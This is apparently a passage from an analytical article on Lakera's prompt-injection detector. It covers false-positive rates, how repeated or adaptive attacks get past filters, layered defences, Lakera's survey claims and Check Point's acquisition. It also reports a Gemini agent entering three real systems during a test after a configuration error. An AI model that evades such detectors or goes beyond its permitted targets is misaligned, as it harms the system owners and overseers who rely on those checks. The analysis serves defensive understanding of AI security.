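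Most of the alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. If 10,000 of the million messages were attacks, about 86% of the alarms would be real. At the 14.4% false positive rate that Waibl and colleagues measured, the application with 1,000 attacks would get almost 144,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. A shopper who has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds, but a security analyst who spends a minute on each of the roughly 2,580 flags in the first case loses 43 hours. Goehausen and Sousa aim for a false positive rate of at most 1%, since they say people start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that level. In this example, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms.

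The 20 missed attacks may sound like a small number, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing the detector, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats the same failed message 50 times will do worse than this, and one who learns from each failure will do better. The 2% is also an average over the attacks in a test, while a real attacker can look for the kinds that the detector misses.

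### Whether a filter can be a security boundary

Critics argue that a filter that works 98% of the time is not a security boundary, because a security boundary holds whatever the attacker sends. Akinrele and Gowda review research in which determined attackers evaded detectors of this kind. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, developers should assume that some attacks will reach the model, and they should limit what it can do when that happens.

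In an interview by Zorz (2026), *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, describes how his team puts a separate check between an AI agent and its tools. The check can let the agent read a database automatically, require approval before it changes anything, and block destructive actions. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials, so it can't get around the check by deciding that an action is justified. Assaraf was mainly criticising companies that rely on written instructions to the model, but his argument also applies to a detector that relies on an estimate of what a text means.

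His example was a recent incident involving Google's Gemini. During a cybersecurity test, a configuration error gave an agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. He said the configuration error caused the incident, not a prompt attack, so a prompt attack detector would have found nothing. Network isolation or a list of permitted targets would still have stopped the agent.

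Defenders of filters reply that nobody should use one alone. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if it gets past the guardrail and the model then produces the harmful output. Suppose 2% of attempts pass the filter and the model produces harmful output for a tenth of those. Each attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 10%, compared with 64% for the filter alone. This assumes that the two defences fail independently. If the same messages tend to get past both, the second layer adds less.

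An application can also stop people from trying 50 times, for instance with the three-flag rule from the Gandalf experiment. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker has only about a 6% chance of getting a message through before the third flag. But someone who can open 17 accounts gets 51 attempts, so the rule works best where accounts are hard to obtain. It also works poorly against indirect attacks, such as a malicious email, because ending the session would lock out the recipient and leave the sender free to write another.

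Haber has not claimed that a filter is enough, and he has said that nobody could "solve AI security". Lakera is less careful on its product page, where it advertises "rock solid security". The product includes one firm limit of the kind the critics want, a list of the tools an agent may use.

Companies can only restrict permissions so far, because some agents need dangerous ones to do their job. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, and asking the user to approve every message would remove much of the benefit. A filter is useful for the actions an agent can still take after a company has removed every permission the agent doesn't need. How good the filter needs to be depends on those actions. A missed attack on a shop's chatbot with no tools or private data may lead to an embarrassing reply, but one missed attack in 50 could be far too many for an agent that can make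 payments.

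## Lakera's surveys and the claim that AI security is a separate market

Haber told Pulse 2.0 that he and his co-founders had "noticed a massive white space in security", because traditional products could not handle problems specific to AI. He later told Citi Ventures that the industry had entered "Cybersecurity 2.0", in which companies protect AI systems with other AI built for that purpose.

The commercial claim could be wrong even if the technical one is right. A company may need protection from prompt attacks but prefer to get it from the firewall vendor, cloud provider or model maker it already pays. That would leave little market for specialists like Lakera.

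When Pulse 2.0 asked Haber how large the market for AI security was, he said it was "tough to quantify" because the category was so young. He gave figures for two related markets instead, about $203 billion for all of cybersecurity in 2022 and about $150 billion for all of AI in 2023. Spending on securing AI could be a tiny fraction of either, but Pulse 2.0 still put a "$200+ Billion Market" in its headline. Lakera has published two surveys to show that companies need what it sells.

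### The 2024 survey

Lakera ran its first survey from 15 to 22 May 2024. The press release announcing the results, *While GenAI Adoption Surges, Report Shows Security Preparedness Lags* (Lakera, 2024), gives the number of responses as 1,000, while *Lakera Report* (Haber, 2024), a post on the company's blog, gives it as 1,070. The questions were about generative AI, meaning LLMs and similar systems that produce text or images. Of the respondents, 42% said their organisations were using it, 45% were exploring it and 9% had no plans to. Only 5% rated their confidence in their security at five out of five.

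The press release's subheading misleadingly claims that 95% of cybersecurity experts have "low confidence" in their security for generative AI. The 95% is everyone who rated their confidence below five out of five, including those who chose four. Haber's post is more careful and puts 86% at "moderate or low". He also describes the respondents as AI and security professionals, including executives and developers, a broader group than cybersecurity experts.

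Even the correct 5% is hard to interpret, because neither account compares it with confidence in ordinary security. Few security professionals would claim complete confidence in any of their defenses. If 5% of them also had complete confidence in their email security, the figure would not show that AI is different.

Haber ended his post with "We need AI to protect AI", a claim the survey can't establish. People who lack confidence in their security might want a product like Lakera Guard, but they might also want more staff, better models or fewer permissions for their chatbots. Only 22% had adopted threat modelling for AI, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. A company can do much of this without buying a detector.

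Haber also cited the game Gandalf as evidence that everyone is now a potential hacker. About 200,000 of its more than one million players had beaten all seven core levels, and according to the press release they needed 45 minutes on average to get past level seven. But a game has to be winnable, so its success rate is a poor guide to how easily the same people could break into a bank's chatbot.

### The 2025 survey

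The second survey, Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), was much smaller. The company collected 189 responses between June and August 2025 and kept 183 after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and irrelevant entries. It found respondents through its professional network, industry mailing lists and invitations to Gandalf players in relevant jobs. This time 45% said their organisations were using generative AI, and 4% gave their security the highest rating. Fifteen percent reported a security incident related to generative AI in the past year, up from about 9% in 2024.

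With 183 respondents, 4% is about seven people and 15% is about 27. The usual formula for the margin of error, at the 95% level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. For p = 0.15 and n = 183, the margin is about 5 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

Comparing the two years requires allowing for the error in both surveys. The margin on the 2024 figure is about 1.8 points, assuming 1,000 respondents. Combining it with the other survey's margin of 5.2 points gives √(5.2² + 1.8²), or about 5.5 points. The 6-point rise in reported incidents could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 11.5 points.

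By that calculation, incidents probably rose, but by an unknown amount. The formula also assumes random samples, which these were not. Someone who plays a game about prompt attacks is more likely to recognise one at work, and perhaps more likely to answer a survey about them. If Lakera reached more of these people in 2025 than in 2024, reported incidents could have risen without the real rate changing.

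In a blog post promoting the report, Lakera called the growth in adoption from 42% to 45% a "massive leap". The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11.

The use of generative AI may not have grown between 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the three stages of adoption (using, exploring and planning) add up to 100%, leaving nobody in the "no plans" group, which made up 9% of the 2024 sample. Without that group, 46% of the 2024 respondents were already using generative AI, slightly more than in 2025.

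Confidence may even have improved. The share giving the top score fell from 5% to 4%, but 19% gave a four or a five in 2025, up from at most 14% in 2024, when 86% had moderate or low confidence. This difference is also small enough to be chance, but it hardly suggests that companies felt less secure.

The report sorts some respondents into four types by confidence and concern. It labels those with high confidence "mature" if their concern is also high and "complacent" if it is low. The other two types are "vulnerable" and "unaware". There is no type for a company that worries little because it has limited what its AI can do. This suits Lakera, which sells security, because every company is treated as either having a problem or being right to keep worrying.

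The report's methodology included three caveats that Lakera left out of its marketing blog post. Lakera called the findings a "directional snapshot" rather than a representative sample, told readers not to rely on small differences, and warned that its recruitment channels may have favoured security-conscious people and early adopters.

The answers about obstacles may be the most useful for the commercial question. A shortage of skilled people came first, at 39%, followed by difficulty fitting generative AI into existing systems, at 27%. Companies with these problems may well want to buy protection instead of building it, but they also have reason to avoid another separate product that someone has to install, tune and watch.

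### Why other surveys report more incidents

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) has much higher numbers. Cybersecurity Insiders, a research company, surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 with Check Point's support. The survey found that 54% of organisations had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident and another 24% suspected one.

Lakera's 15% and Check Point's 78% are not directly comparable, so they don't show how much incidents rose in a year. Lakera asked about the past year, while Check Point set no time limit, included suspected incidents and defined an incident far more broadly. The most common type in Check Point's survey was employees using AI tools without approval (41%), followed by attackers using AI-generated content, for example in phishing emails or deepfakes (37%), and sensitive data leaking to or through AI services (32%).

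Many of these incidents have nothing to do with prompt attacks. If an employee pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot, Lakera Guard wouldn't receive the message, because it checks only what a developer sends it. A criminal who uses an LLM to write a phishing email may not touch the victim's AI systems. The incidents also varied in seriousness, with 27% of respondents describing their organisation's most significant one as minor and 8% as severe.

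The security company Zenity commissioned a third survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to TechInformed, 47% of organisations in that survey had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. This is three times the share Lakera found for incidents involving any generative AI, although Lakera's survey was a year earlier, when only 14% of its respondents had agents in production. Security companies paid for all three surveys, which mainly show that the results depend on which organisations are asked and what is counted.

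Other answers in Check Point's survey bear more directly on Haber's claim and support his view that older tools leave a gap, though Check Point has an interest in these answers too. Only 22% of respondents rated their web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, as effective against attacks specific to generative AI, such as prompt injection. Only 13% could automatically block malicious prompts in real time. And 83% thought generative AI was harder to secure than traditional applications, which is the kind of comparison missing from Lakera's 2024 results.

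The surveys give less support to the idea that specialists will fill the gap. Asked about their main investment in AI security over the next 12 months, 37% of respondents planned to consolidate around platform vendors they already used, and 20% planned to buy specialist tools. The remaining 43% chose to wait, build their own or rely on services. This result probably suits Check Point, which sells a platform, but Lakera's findings about skills and integration support the same conclusion.

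### From $10 million to Check Point

Investors bet that AI security would be a separate market. Lakera raised $10 million in 2023 in a round led by the venture firm Redalpine. In July 2024 it raised another $20 million in a round led by Atomico, bringing the total to $30 million. Goldman reported that the company did not disclose its valuation.

She named Dropbox and Citi as customers, and the venture arms of both had joined the 2024 round. They may have invested because they liked the product, but their investment also makes them less independent as references. Matt Carbonara of Citi Ventures told her, "When you have new attack surfaces, you need new countermeasures." That is a good argument for building countermeasures, but it doesn't show who will sell them.

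On 16 September 2025, Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera. The announcement didn't include a price, but *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*, in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, estimated it at $300 million. The article also reported that Lakera had about 70 employees and that Check Point had looked at more than 20 AI security start-ups before choosing it, so Lakera evidently had competitors in this market.

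The official figure is lower than the $300 million estimate. In its annual results in February 2026, Check Point (2026) said it had completed the purchase in the fourth quarter of 2025 for about $190 million in net cash. "Net" normally means after subtracting the cash held by the company being bought, and a cash figure leaves out any payment in shares. The estimate might include such items, or it might have been too high.

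Check Point paid $190 million for Lakera, more than six times what investors had put in, which was a good return on a four-year-old company. The purchase was modest for Check Point, which had revenue of $2.7 billion in 2025 and spent about $425 million buying back its own shares in the same quarter as the deal. The price shows that Lakera's technology and staff were valuable to a larger security firm, but not that Lakera could have grown into one. Check Point did not disclose Lakera's revenue when it announced the deal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price reflected existing sales.

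Haber said at the time that joining Check Point would let Lakera "accelerate and scale our mission globally". Check Point planned to build a global centre for AI security around Lakera, and Calcalist reported that its Zurich office would become the research hub. Check Point launched AI Defense Plane in March 2026, and Haber spoke for it as vice-president of AI security (Check Point, 2026). The product covers employees' use of AI, a company's own applications and agents, and testing by simulated attack. It combines Lakera's technology with that of Cyata, a start-up that finds and assesses AI agents, and with Check Point's existing threat intelligence.

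In July 2026, Check Point announced that it would offer AI security directly from its firewall, its oldest product, which it first sold in 1994. Halperin (2026), in *צ'ק פוינט חוזרת למקורות* ("Check Point returns to its roots"), reported the move alongside financial results showing little or no revenue growth. A firewall customer who can get AI security from the same product has less reason to look for a specialist.

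### A market or a feature

Lakera was one of several AI security start-ups bought by larger firms. Calcalist listed three similar deals: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Tenable bought Apex. In *Cyber-security-related M&A*, Shin (2026) counted 96 acquisitions across cybersecurity in 2025 and named AI security as one of the areas where major firms were consolidating. The larger firms are also merging with each other. In *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market*, Eddy and Walker (2026) reported that CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Zscaler for $44 billion, combining the protection of devices and networks under one brand. That deal is over 200 times the size of Lakera's and wasn't mainly about securing AI, but it gives AI security specialists an even larger competitor.

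Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects several kinds of AI security product to become part of these platforms. In an October interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he said standalone detection of prompt injection is "on borrowed time" because gateways and model makers' own guardrails will absorb it. This has already begun, as the Apache APISIX gateway has a Lakera plugin and Anthropic builds safeguards into its browser agent.

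Care does expect one category to survive: products that decide, while an agent is running, what it may do and on whose behalf. He compares it to fraud prevention, a market he helped define when he worked at the research firm Gartner. At first, fraud fell between the payments, risk and IT teams, and no one owned the budget. Vendors sold separate tools for tasks such as recognising devices and applying rules. Fraud prevention became a market when buyers realised that they needed to combine the signals from these tools and decide on each transaction as it happened.

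Haber had already described agents in similar terms, telling Citi Ventures that companies should treat each of an agent's actions as a "security-critical transaction". If Care is right, Haber has identified the part of AI security that could last. But Lakera became known for the part that Care expects to disappear, and Citi Ventures called the company a "prompt firewall". Lakera's detector for dangerous tool calls is still in beta.

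Richard Stiennon, an analyst at IT-Harvest, is more sceptical about platforms. He told Breen (2026), in *Platformisation is a myth*, that established vendors could be in serious trouble if they fail to adapt to AI. But they could adapt by buying a company like Lakera, so his warning doesn't necessarily mean that the specialists will stay independent.

Stiennon also divides AI security into two markets, one for securing AI systems and one for using AI to do security work. Haber's claim is about the first, but surveys of spending often mix them. In *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that 87% expected their security budgets to rise, and that all seven of the most popular priorities for 2027 involved AI. The priority with the most first-place votes was automating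 the work of security teams. Some chiefs put securing their own AI first, but much of the new money will go to products unrelated to prompt attacks.

Start-ups are still raising money. Care discussed figures showing that funding for cybersecurity as a whole rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, even as the number of deals fell. Companies at the two earliest stages raised $1.16 billion in 62 rounds, an average of nearly $19 million. Care thinks investors favour AI because they expect profitable exits, which are often sales to larger companies. Investors can therefore make money from an AI security start-up without believing that it will remain independent, and Lakera's investors probably made money from its sale.

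Haber's best argument for a lasting market is that companies use models from several makers and want one security policy for all of them. No single model maker has much reason to provide one. But a large security platform can do so as well as a start-up, and Check Point now does. Customers can still buy Lakera's guardrails on their own, so Check Point may learn how many of them want a separate product. Lakera can no longer show whether an independent company could survive on those sales.
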